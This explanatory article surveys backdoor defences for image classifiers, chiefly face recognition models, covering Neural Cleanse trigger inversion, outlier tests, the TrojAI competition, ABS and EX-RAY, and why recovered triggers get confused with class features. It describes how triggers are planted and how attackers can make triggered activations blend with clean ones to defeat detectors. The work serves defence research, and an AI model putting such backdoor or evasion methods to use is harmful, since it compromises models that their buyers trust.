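# Why backdoor defences confuse class features with triggers in face recognition and other large, high-resolution models

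## Backdoors, class features and what a defence has to separate

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Backdoors are a concern mainly because few organisations train their own models from scratch. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see the training data. The agency will not find a backdoor through ordinary testing.

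Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from the main AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Many of these defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. On face recognition models, the reconstruction sometimes looks like part of a face when the real trigger was a coloured square. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, attribute this to defences responding to class features instead of the trigger, especially with large models and high-resolution images. This explanation could be wrong even though the effect occurs, and judging it requires some vocabulary.

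### One backdoored face classifier

Suppose a classifier recognises 65 public figures and nearly always names the person in a photograph correctly. But if a small white square sits in the bottom right corner, it returns the name of person A, whoever is in the picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues built and tested such a model in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which introduced trigger reconstruction. Triggers can also be ordinary objects. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) work with a face model whose trigger can be a pair of green sunglasses or a red hat.

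When a photograph of person B carries the trigger and the model returns "A", B is the source class and A is the target class. In an ordinary backdoor, every class except A can be a source, while a source-specific backdoor works for only some of those classes.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an image with true label $y$, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added and $t$ the target class, then in the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, slightly simplified:

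$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

An attacker wants both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy to be high. In the 65-person model of Wang and colleagues, the attack success rate was 97.03% and the clean accuracy was 95.69%, compared with 98.31% for the same model trained without a backdoor. This loss of 2.62 percentage points was the largest in their experiments, but a buyer would not have the clean version for comparison.

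A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, whereas a backdoor trigger works on many images. But some small patterns, called natural triggers, also work on many images even though nobody planted them. A defence that finds a natural trigger has found a real weakness in the model, but not a backdoor.

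### What the defender holds

A defence is limited by what the defender has access to. In the most restricted case, the defender has only the trained model and a few clean, independently collected images of each class. The defender can then try trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the model classify clean images of everyone else as a given class. The search is repeated for each class. If 64 of the 65 people require a large change and person A requires a tiny one, A is probably the target of a backdoor, and the tiny change is a guess at the trigger. Other methods for the same defender don't use the clean images and instead look for an input that gives one class an unusually high score. The defender never sees a triggered image, and so must recover the trigger from the model's weights, which also encode everything else the model has learned about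 faces.

A defender who also has the training data is much better off, because it may include the attacker's images. The usual method is to run every training image through the model and record the activations, which are the values of its internal units. If the images labelled "A" fall into two clumps, one may consist of other people with the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this training data sanitization in its taxonomy of attacks, and notes that it works less well when the attacker has altered only a small fraction of the data. For its detection method, *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes a defender with full access to the data and model, plus a set of trusted images 1% to 10% the size of the training set.

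The remaining defender runs the model and sees live inputs, so they can wait for the attacker to show the trigger. One approach blends each incoming photograph with photographs of other people and watches the model's output. A normal face soon loses its influence, but a strong trigger may keep the answer fixed on A. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such checks slow the system down and raise some false alarms. Triggers that vary with the input can also evade them.

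These positions can combine, and papers classify them differently. Sun and colleagues distinguish only data-based and model-based defences. Abad and colleagues sort by stage and find that nearly 60% of defences act after training and 33% during it. It still matters who is being defended, because a method that separates triggered training images from clean ones may be excellent yet useless to the agency that bought a finished model.

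### Class features, and the trouble with the word "source"

A face classifier tells people apart by features such as their eyes, hair and mouth. Sun and colleagues call these "source features", which they define as the intrinsic features of the samples, giving facial organs and hair as examples. They use the term for the ordinary features of any class, including the target class, although the name suggests only those of the source class, the person who is really in the photograph. In their running example, the model classifies a triggered photograph of Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman. They complain that when older defences search for a trigger for "Hugh Jackman", they draw Hugh Jackman's own features, which belong to the target class. Yang and colleagues use the less confusing term "intrinsic features" for much the same thing.

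The two kinds of interference come from different people's features. A defender who inverts the model towards Jackman may recover Jackman's features instead of the trigger, because adding a convincing piece of Jackman to other people's photographs can also make the model output "Jackman". When a defender examines a suspicious photograph of DiCaprio, DiCaprio's own features are in the picture and may mask the trigger.

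Yang and colleagues give the clearest account of why the target's own features get in the way. Many detectors compute a score for every class and raise an alarm if one class stands out. Every class's own features contribute to its score, and the trigger adds only to the target's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people's own features contribute 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, and that the trigger adds 4 to one of the people with 4. The target now scores 8, which would stand out if not for the person with 9, who perhaps has a very distinctive face. The defender therefore either misses the backdoor or accuses the wrong class. In a clean model, the same person could set off a false alarm.

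This argument requires only that some classes have much stronger features than others. That can happen with traffic signs, so the argument is not specific to faces or large images. If the problem is worse in face recognition, then something about faces, or about the models people use for them, must increase the imbalance, and that claim needs separate evidence.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature in the data, and that nobody can distinguish it from the other features without some assumption about the data or the attack. They show that hats can serve as a trigger for "cat" in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible training image. They also show that a small picture of a tennis ball pushes an ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball"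 even when nobody has tampered with the classifier. Their argument is about finding an attacker's images in a training set, but a defender who has only the model and a few clean images is hardly in a stronger position.

This means that every defence rests on an assumption, not that defence is hopeless. Khaddaj and colleagues go through the common assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or that triggered and clean images produce separable activations. Each assumption fails in its own way. When a defence returns part of a face, the assumption that the trigger is smaller than anything made of class features is a likely one to have failed.

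### Three forms of entanglement

Source-feature entanglement means that a defender cannot easily tell the effect of a trigger from the effect of source features. It covers at least three situations, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most obvious source of confusion is overlap in the image. A pair of sunglasses used as a trigger covers the eyes, which the model also uses to recognise people. Early experiments deliberately avoided this overlap. Wang and colleagues put their white square in the corner so that it would not cover any important part of the image, and in the 65-person model it measured 24 by 24 pixels, about 1% of the picture. With a trigger like that, location alone is a strong clue, because a reconstruction in the corner is probably the trigger and one across the nose probably is not. Location doesn't help in the same way with sunglasses, because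 a reconstruction over the eyes could be either the trigger or a class feature.

A trigger can also share internal features with a class, wherever it sits in the image, so that a marked photograph of B produces almost the same activations as a real photograph of A. Ordinary backdoors work differently. When Tang and colleagues pasted triggers onto random images belonging to no class, their backdoored traffic-sign models assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, so the trigger was working independently of the rest of the image. When they plotted the activations, triggered images were separate from real images of the target class, even though the model gave both the same label. Defences that cluster activations depend on this separation, which Tang and colleagues found an attacker could remove.

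In the third situation, the trigger works only alongside certain other features. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a mark makes the model take one crooked system administrator for the CEO but has no effect on anyone else who shows it. This undermines the usual form of trigger inversion, which looks for one change that works on everybody's photographs, because no small planted change works on everybody here. The accompanying feature need not be a person's identity. Sun and colleagues describe a backdoor that works on any face but needs both sunglasses and a smile. A smile doesn't identify anyone, so it is a stretch to call it a class feature, and a defence that misses this backdoor has not necessarily confused the trigger with anyone's face.

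These forms can occur separately. A mark in the corner that works only on the administrator doesn't overlap with any class feature, and sunglasses that work on everyone may still produce activations unlike those of any real person. But the forms are related in practice. Tang and colleagues found that making a trigger depend on the source class also blurred the difference between the activations of triggered and clean images, presumably because the model then has to use the face and the mark together.

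### What counts as large, and as face recognition

In this literature, "large" and "high-resolution" refer to modest model and image sizes. Sun and colleagues' face model is a VGG-16, a sixteen-layer convolutional network design from the mid-2010s. It has 122,245,715 parameters, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and distinguishes 83 people. Wang and colleagues used networks of the same general design and image size, with 65 people in one case and 2,622 in others. These models are small by the standards of 2026, when models with billions of parameters are routine.

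Face recognition and other high-resolution models count as large here because their inputs are much bigger than the images on which most backdoor defences have been tested. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and small colour photographs at 32 by 32. Only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet, for which 224 by 224 is a usual input size. An image of that size has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

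Other things also change between the traffic-sign model and the face model of Sun and colleagues: the parameters increase about 214-fold, the classes go from 43 to 83, and the images change from signs to faces. If a defence does worse on the face model, we cannot tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible. One of the other face models of Wang and colleagues breaks the pattern, with 1,283 people but images of only 55 by 47 pixels. This combination poses a different kind of difficulty from few classes and large images. For example, a defence that searches once per class will take longer on 1,283 people, however small the images are.

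All of these are closed-set systems. *FACESEC* (2021), a study of attacks on face recognition, defines a closed-set system as one that chooses among a fixed set of people who were in the training data. An open-set system instead turns each face into a list of numbers and compares them with the numbers for enrolled faces, so it can handle people who weren't in the training data.

Modern face recognition is mostly open-set. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, calls the closed-set classifiers used in most earlier backdoor work unrealistic. "High-resolution" is also a relative term in the systems tested. The network that locates faces in a scene takes images of 640 by 640 pixels, but the one that computes the numbers for each face takes only 112 by 112, a quarter of the pixels that the VGG-16 classifiers receive.

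## Neural Cleanse on face recognition models: recovering a trigger by optimisation

Closed-set face classifiers were among the first models from which researchers tried to recover a trigger. When Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019, four of the six backdoored models in their main tests recognised faces. Later defences often keep the basic design of Neural Cleanse.

The method is the class-by-class search outlined in the previous section, which looks for a class that needs an unusually small change. Write $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger and $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$. Wang and colleagues then expect that

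$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on everybody, since the trigger is itself one of the changes that make the model identify everybody as the target. The right-hand inequality is an assumption that, for anyone who isn't the backdoor's target, adding that person's features cannot make the model identify everybody as them with as small a change.

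### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse represents a candidate trigger as two grids of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the photograph at that point. For row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$, the altered image $x'$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

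The photograph keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. A mask value of 0.25 with a black pattern lowers a pixel's brightness from 200 to 150. Attackers had mostly used masks containing only 0s and 1s, but the values in between let the optimiser improve the mask in small steps. The same mask and pattern are applied to every photograph, so the method can only represent a trigger whose shape and position stay the same across photographs.

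For a suspected target class $t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{over the clean images } x.$$

Here $f(x')$ stands for the model's class probabilities, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives $t$ a low probability. The second term, the L1 norm of the mask, is the sum of all the mask values. For an all-or-nothing mask it is the number of pixels replaced, so a square of 24 by 24 pixels has a norm of 576. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to analyse captured backdoor attacks, describes starting with a small weight, so that the search finds something that works, and then raising the weight to shrink it. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight so that more than 99% of the clean images still end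 up in class $t$.

The defender repeats the search for every class. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a defence that builds on Neural Cleanse, points out that the optimisation always returns some solution, whether or not the model has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which tests defences on CLIP, confirms this on a much newer image-and-text model, where the recovered patterns had success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored classes. A working pattern is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and the defender has to judge by the size of the mask alone.

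The objective does not distinguish between a planted square and a nose. If pasting A's eyebrows onto every face made the model identify everyone as A, using fewer pixels than the planted trigger, the eyebrows would be the correct solution to the problem as Wang and colleagues posed it. So when the search returns part of a face, the optimisation may have worked perfectly.

### Deciding which mask is too small

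Once every class has a mask norm $s_i$, the defender looks for one that is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort much. It is the median distance of the norms from their own median. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)|.$$

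The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The test flags any class with a norm below the median and an index above 2.

Suppose a model recognises six people, and the masks Neural Cleanse recovers for them have norms of 400, 420, 380, 410, 171 and 300. These numbers are invented, though 171 is close to a real result below. The median is 390, and the distances from it are 10, 30, 10, 20, 219 and 90. The median distance is 25, which the constant scales up to about 37. The person with 171 is the backdoor's target and gets an index of 219/37, or about 5.9. But the person with 300 gets an index of about 2.4 and is also flagged, although no backdoor targets them. Perhaps they have a heavy fringe that is easy to add to other people's photographs.

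Whether this person is wrongly flagged depends heavily on the other people's norms. If the four ordinary norms had been 330, 380, 410 and 460, the person with 300 would score only 0.7 and would not be flagged. The backdoored class would fall to 2.3, just above the threshold. Uneven class features can therefore also hide a real trigger, by widening the spread of norms until the trigger's norm no longer stands out.

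The test also assumes that most classes have no backdoor. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more and more classes of a traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one. The search still recovered the right trigger for each of these classes, and their masks were all smaller than those of the clean classes, so the failure was statistical and unrelated to class features.

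### The results on faces

One of the four face models was the 65-person PubFig model from the previous section, whose trigger was a white square in the corner. Another used YouTube Face, a set of small images from videos, and had a similar square as its trigger. The other two were versions of VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 people. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors in them with the Trojan Attack, which fits the trigger to particular internal units. One had a square as its trigger and the other a watermark, each covering about 7% of the picture.

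| Model | Classes | Image size in pixels | Planted mask norm | Recovered mask norm | Innocent classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, Trojan Square | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
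| VGG-Face, Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse found the infected class in all six models. The infected models all had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean versions all stayed below 2. Guo and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse to detect a Trojan Attack on a face model at 224 by 224 pixels, with no false alarms.

PubFig is the most informative case because it combines a sixteen-layer network, high-resolution images and faces, the setting where later work reports trouble. Neural Cleanse still identified the right person as the target, flagged nobody else and placed the recovered trigger in the right corner. Large images and large models are therefore not enough to explain the later failures, such as Sun and colleagues' example of Neural Cleanse producing a face instead of a trigger. The PubFig result is narrow, though, because the trigger was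 small, worked on everybody and sat well away from the face.

The 23 false alarms on YouTube Face are harder to interpret. If mask norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of innocent classes, or 29 out of 1,282, would cross the threshold by chance. The number of people alone could then explain the false alarms, whatever their facial features. But the clean model had just as many people, and none of them crossed the threshold. Something about the backdoored model, or about that training run, seems to have made some innocent people easier to imitate.

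Wang and colleagues say the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the rest and that the model's owner should treat this as a warning. They don't report what the 23 patterns looked like, so a link to facial features is plausible but unproven. Raj and colleagues later used the same dataset and network design and got false alarms on half of their clean models, though their method looked for wearable objects.

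### Finding the class without finding the trigger

The table also shows that the recovered triggers were less complete on the large images. On the digits, signs and small faces, the recovered mask had between 75% and 92% of the norm of the planted one. On PubFig it had 30%, on Trojan Watermark 16% and on Trojan Square 9%. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the recovered triggers differ from the planted ones. The model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the penalty on size removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

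In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger also lay in a different part of the image from the original. Wang and colleagues think the attack disturbed many internal units besides the intended ones, which left the model open to a wide range of patterns, and the search returned the smallest. The recovered trigger might instead have been a feature of the target's face. Wang and colleagues compared the 1% of units in the model's second-to-last layer that were most important to each trigger. Units in both sets made up about 10% of the units in either set in Trojan Square, compared with 78% in PubFig.

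A pattern made of the target's own features could produce the same result, so this comparison is inconclusive. The clean model is better evidence because it had no outlying class before the attack, which suggests that the attack created the weakness or at least made it much worse.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair Trojan Square by switching off the units that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the units off, the recovered trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's own trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Because the two triggers differed, a defender who tested the repair with the recovered one would have wrongly thought it had worked. Retraining was more effective. After one pass over correctly labelled images, some carrying the recovered trigger, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.7%.

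Guo and colleagues measured recovery over a wider range of triggers. They placed squares and browser logos of various sizes in different corners of the images to backdoor traffic-sign models at 32 by 32 pixels and models trained on 50 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224. Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor in both settings, and they concluded that image size made little difference to detection. Recovery differed more clearly between the two. On the traffic signs, the recovered pattern covered between 14% and 75% of the true trigger's area. On ImageNet it never covered more than 13.5%, and in three models it missed the trigger entirely. The images and networks also differed between the settings, so resolution may not be the whole cause, but the PubFig and VGG-Face results fit the same pattern.

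The poor detection rate on traffic signs is puzzling, because Wang and colleagues reported success there with square triggers of similar sizes. Differences in settings may explain some of the gap.

Some of the false triggers that Guo and colleagues saw were compact patches lying across the traffic sign. This is close to the confusion that Sun and colleagues describe for faces, and it occurred on tiny images. TABOR discourages such patches by requiring the model to classify the picture correctly once the suspected trigger area is blanked out. Guo and colleagues could require this because they considered only triggers in the corners. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, blanking it out also removes the eyes, so the same rule might discourage the real trigger.

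### How the cost grows

For each class, the search optimises one mask value per pixel and one pattern value per pixel and colour channel. That makes 1,568 values for a 28 by 28 greyscale digit, 10,340 for a 55 by 47 colour image, and 200,704 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which is 128 times as many as for the digit. Each step also runs images through the network, which takes longer when the network is deeper.

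The search must be repeated for every class. On YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card. For the VGG-Face models, Wang and colleagues put the full analysis at up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. VGG-Face has about twice as many people, but each search takes about 38 times as long, so most of the increase comes from the larger images and network. Newer hardware shortens all of these times without changing their proportions much.

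Wang and colleagues also devised a faster version. The search finds roughly the right mask within a few steps and then mostly trims it. The faster version therefore starts the search for every class, ranks the classes by mask norm after each step and tracks the 100 with the smallest norms. Once more than 50 of these stay on the list from one step to the next, ten times in a row, it completes the search for only the current 100 and another 100 classes chosen at random as a baseline for an ordinary norm.

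On YouTube Face, the faster version took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. It found the infected class with almost the same anomaly index (3.92 against 3.91) and wrongly flagged 9 uninfected classes instead of 23. All the VGG-Face results come from the faster version, so their low false-alarm counts are better compared with the 9.

The shortcut fails if the target's mask is still large when the scan picks its shortlist. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI, a US government competition in finding backdoored models. The model had 14 classes and the shortlist held 5. After ten steps, the true target still ranked behind most of the other classes, so the scan dropped it. Across four rounds of the competition, the shortlist version classified only 58% of models correctly, when about half of the models had backdoors.

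The shortlist was only part of the problem. In the one round where Shen and colleagues could finish the full search, it scored 72%, against 71% for the shortlist version. On 14 ImageNet models with 1,000 classes each, the full search scored 71% and took about 61 hours per model, while the shortlist version scored 64% in about 12 hours. That gap in accuracy is a difference of one model. Shen and colleagues argue that exhaustive searching can itself do harm, because the longer the search works on classes that are not backdoor targets, the more small natural triggers it finds. If so, having more classes makes the search less accurate as well as slower.

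Another way to save time is to search without choosing a target class. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search for one pattern that sends all images to the same class, whichever it is, so the number of searches no longer depends on the number of classes. This method checked ten traffic-sign models in about 2 hours, while Neural Cleanse needed more than 9. It needed 43 times fewer searches, but each took roughly ten times as long, so the total time fell by much less. The saving should be far larger with 1,283 or 2,622 people, provided the longer search still works on faces.

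### Larger triggers and triggers for particular people

Wang and colleagues also tested triggers that broke their assumptions. On the traffic signs, they enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered mask grew with it, and beyond 14 by 14 its norm was indistinguishable from those of the uninfected classes.

The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how large a change the innocent classes require. Wang and colleagues expect this change to be larger when a model has more classes, so having more people to recognise should help the defender in this respect. Their results are consistent with this. They could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on the ten-digit task, and up to 39% on YouTube Face. If the largest YouTube Face trigger was a square in the corner like the others, it reached past the middle of the picture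 and must have covered part of the face. Overlap with the face would then not have been enough to hide it, although a plain white block does not resemble a facial feature.

A trigger can also spread over the whole image. Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ImageNet models with WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the entire picture. The recovered masks were too large to distinguish from big natural features, such as a whole cat pasted over another photograph, and the method classified only 65% of the models correctly. Neural Cleanse separates triggers from class features by size, so it can confuse the two when the trigger is this large, even if the trigger doesn't resemble any class.

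To find source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on some people, Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes separately, using only images of the source. This worked on a digit model with one backdoored pair. That model has only 90 pairs to search, but YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, has more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could avoid most of this extra computation, but left the details to future work. Shen and colleagues could not finish the pairwise search on ImageNet models with 1,000 classes.

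Cheng and colleagues compared different kinds of attack while keeping the image size at 224 by 224 pixels. They used TrojAI models that classify artificial traffic signs set against street scenes, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of attack. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger worked on every class, but only 53% when it worked on a single source class, little better than guessing. ABS, which Cheng and colleagues say examines each pair of classes, classified 83% correctly in the same single-source set.

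## Triggers found in clean models: the TrojAI competition and EX-RAY

Searching pair by pair helps a scanner such as ABS catch source-specific backdoors, but it also makes natural triggers easier to find. If two people, A and B, look alike, a tiny change can make the model classify B as A, whereas a change that makes it classify everybody as A has to work even on the people who look least like A.

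In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied these natural triggers and built a filter meant to separate them from planted ones. Most of their models came from the TrojAI competition.

### Why similar classes produce small triggers

In one clean TrojAI model, two of the road sign classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the other sign's symbol. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported a backdoor. Any model that can tell these two signs apart has to respond strongly to the symbol, so a patch like this can work even when the model has no backdoor.

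The same thing happens with photographs. In a clean ImageNet model they had downloaded, Liu and colleagues found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that looked something like the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When they pasted it into the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, the model classified 78% of them as juncos. At 625 pixels, the patch is slightly larger than the 576-pixel white square that Wang and colleagues planted as a trigger in their PubFig face model, so size would hardly distinguish the two. Position wouldn't help either, because both worked from a corner.

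Some natural trigger exists between any two classes if the defender allows it to be large enough. Liu and colleagues point out that replacing 80% of a picture with a picture of something else will very probably change the model's answer. The more similar the classes are, the smaller the trigger can be. This should matter for faces, because a model that recognises 2,622 people has nearly 6.9 million ordered pairs of people, and some of those pairs will be close lookalikes. However, this inference extrapolates from birds and road signs, since Liu and colleagues did not scan any face models.

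Natural triggers also occur in models trained on images other than TrojAI's artificial signs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that ordinary models contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, including a patch trigger in a VGG-16, the same network design as Sun and colleagues' face model.

Class features may also make a scanner miss a real backdoor. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on 100 backdoored CIFAR-10 models in *Universal Soldier*, and it missed seven. They think the search had settled on a distinctive feature of the target class, such as an aeroplane's wings, though they support this with an example picture rather than a count. The planted triggers measured only 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels, while the masks recovered from clean models had an average norm of about 52. Because the triggers were much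 smaller than any class feature, the search should have found them instead. The misses therefore look more like the optimiser getting stuck than like a class feature being smaller than the trigger. They were no more common with larger images, as Neural Cleanse missed one backdoor in 45 on models of ten ImageNet classes.

### The price of allowing larger triggers

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI in rounds. In each round, teams received a large collection of models and had to identify the ones with backdoors. The round 2 training collection contained 552 clean and 552 backdoored models, built on 22 network designs. Each model classified images of 5 to 25 artificial road signs against street photographs. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign in half of the backdoored models and an Instagram-style filter over the whole image in the other half. Teams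 also had a few clean images for each model.

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, first examines how individual internal units behave to narrow down the possible target classes. It then optimises a patch that makes the model classify every available image of one class as another. The user has to set a maximum size for this patch, and no maximum worked well in round 2. The planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a maximum of a few hundred pixels is too small to recover the largest ones in full. When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum to 3,200, ABS wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

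They chose 900 pixels for their main test. ABS then found 254 of the 276 polygon backdoors but also flagged 218 clean models. Its accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for calling every model clean. Neural Cleanse did worse, finding 180 backdoors and flagging 332 clean models. In Wang and colleagues' original tests, no clean model had crossed Neural Cleanse's threshold. The similarity of the TrojAI signs probably explains part of the difference. The outlier test also has little data when a model has only five classes to compare.

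A shortage of clean images also caused false alarms. In round 4, the organisers cut the number of images from 10–20 to 2–5. ABS's accuracy on the polygon models fell to 0.44, while labelling every model clean would have scored 0.78. A patch that has to work on only a few images can rely on incidental details of those images, and it needn't resemble any class. So a false alarm in TrojAI doesn't necessarily mean that the defence mistook class features for a trigger.

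*Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) attributes many false alarms from two other scanners, TABOR and DLTND, to small natural features that behave like triggers.

### Symmetric feature differencing

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and tests whether it consists of the features that normally separate the two classes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Putting Brian's nose on Alex's picture turns it into a picture of Brian, and the reverse swap turns Brian into Alex. A trigger that turns Alex into Brian is natural if it amounts to Brian's nose, and somebody probably planted it if it amounts to something else.

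Checking whether triggered images produce activations close to those of the target class is not enough to tell a natural trigger from a planted one. Liu and colleagues tried this on the blue-octagon model and on a model with a planted purple polygon. The distance was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the planted one, but the check would work only if the natural trigger were closer. Most of the activations compared have little to do with telling the two classes apart, and they can outweigh the ones that do.

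EX-RAY therefore looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates the two classes. It splits the network at one of its later layers, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ computes the activations at that layer and $h$ turns them into an answer. The layer holds many feature maps, each a grid of activations showing where in the image some feature occurs. The mask $M$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map. (The masks of Neural Cleanse apply to pixels, whereas this one applies to internal features.) Take an image $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$. The mask has to satisfy two conditions:

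$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_V) + M\cdot g(x_T)\big) = T,$$
$$h\big(M\cdot g(x_V) + (1-M)\cdot g(x_T)\big) = V.$$

Where $M$ is 1, the two images swap feature maps, and where it is 0 they keep their own. Values in between mix the two. After the swap, the model has to classify the source image as the target class and the target image as the source class. A mask of all 1s always works for images the model classifies correctly, because it swaps everything. The optimiser starts from that mask and minimises the sum of the mask's entries, with a heavy penalty whenever either image is not classified as required. To find one mask for a whole class, it pairs the available images of the two classes at random and adds up the losses over the pairs.

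Liu and colleagues compute two such masks. $M_1$ separates ordinary images of $V$ from ordinary images of $T$, and so records the natural difference between the classes. $M_2$ separates images of $V$ from the same images with the suspected trigger added, and so records what the trigger changes. They count the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) \;>\; \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8.$$

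In an invented example, the layer has five feature maps and the class difference is $M_1 = (0,\ 0.2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, which sums to 2. A trigger with $M_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.8)$ sums to 1.8 and overlaps with $M_1$ by 1.7. The threshold is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so the trigger counts as natural. A trigger with $M_2 = (1,\ 0.7,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$ also sums to 1.8 but overlaps by only 0.3, which suggests it was planted.

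Sometimes the optimiser returns two different masks that have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also checks whether each mask works in the other's place, requiring a success rate above 80% for every swap. If all the triggers recovered from a model are natural, EX-RAY classifies the model as clean.

### Why one direction is not enough

Only the upper condition, which turns source images into the target class, resembles what a trigger does. But a trigger can either add features of the target or hide features of the source, leaving the target as the next best answer. A mask that only has to turn $V$ into $T$ may include the added features but miss the hidden ones. Requiring the same mask to turn $T$ back into $V$ forces it to include whatever makes $V$ recognisable.

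Liu and colleagues give an example from a clean round 3 model, where ABS had found a natural trigger resembling the target sign's symbol. The one-directional masks for the trigger and for the class difference shared only one entry, while the two-directional masks overlapped heavily.

Across the round 2 polygon models, the version that only turned $V$ into $T$ left 19 false alarms, the same number as the full method, but kept 157 real detections compared with the full method's 198. The example suggested that this version would leave more false alarms rather than lose real detections. Perhaps its less reliable masks needed a more lenient threshold, which would have let planted triggers pass as natural.

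### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

The table gives the results of ABS alone and of ABS followed by EX-RAY. The last column shows the accuracy from labelling every model clean.

| Models | Backdoored / clean | Backdoors found | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy if all called clean |
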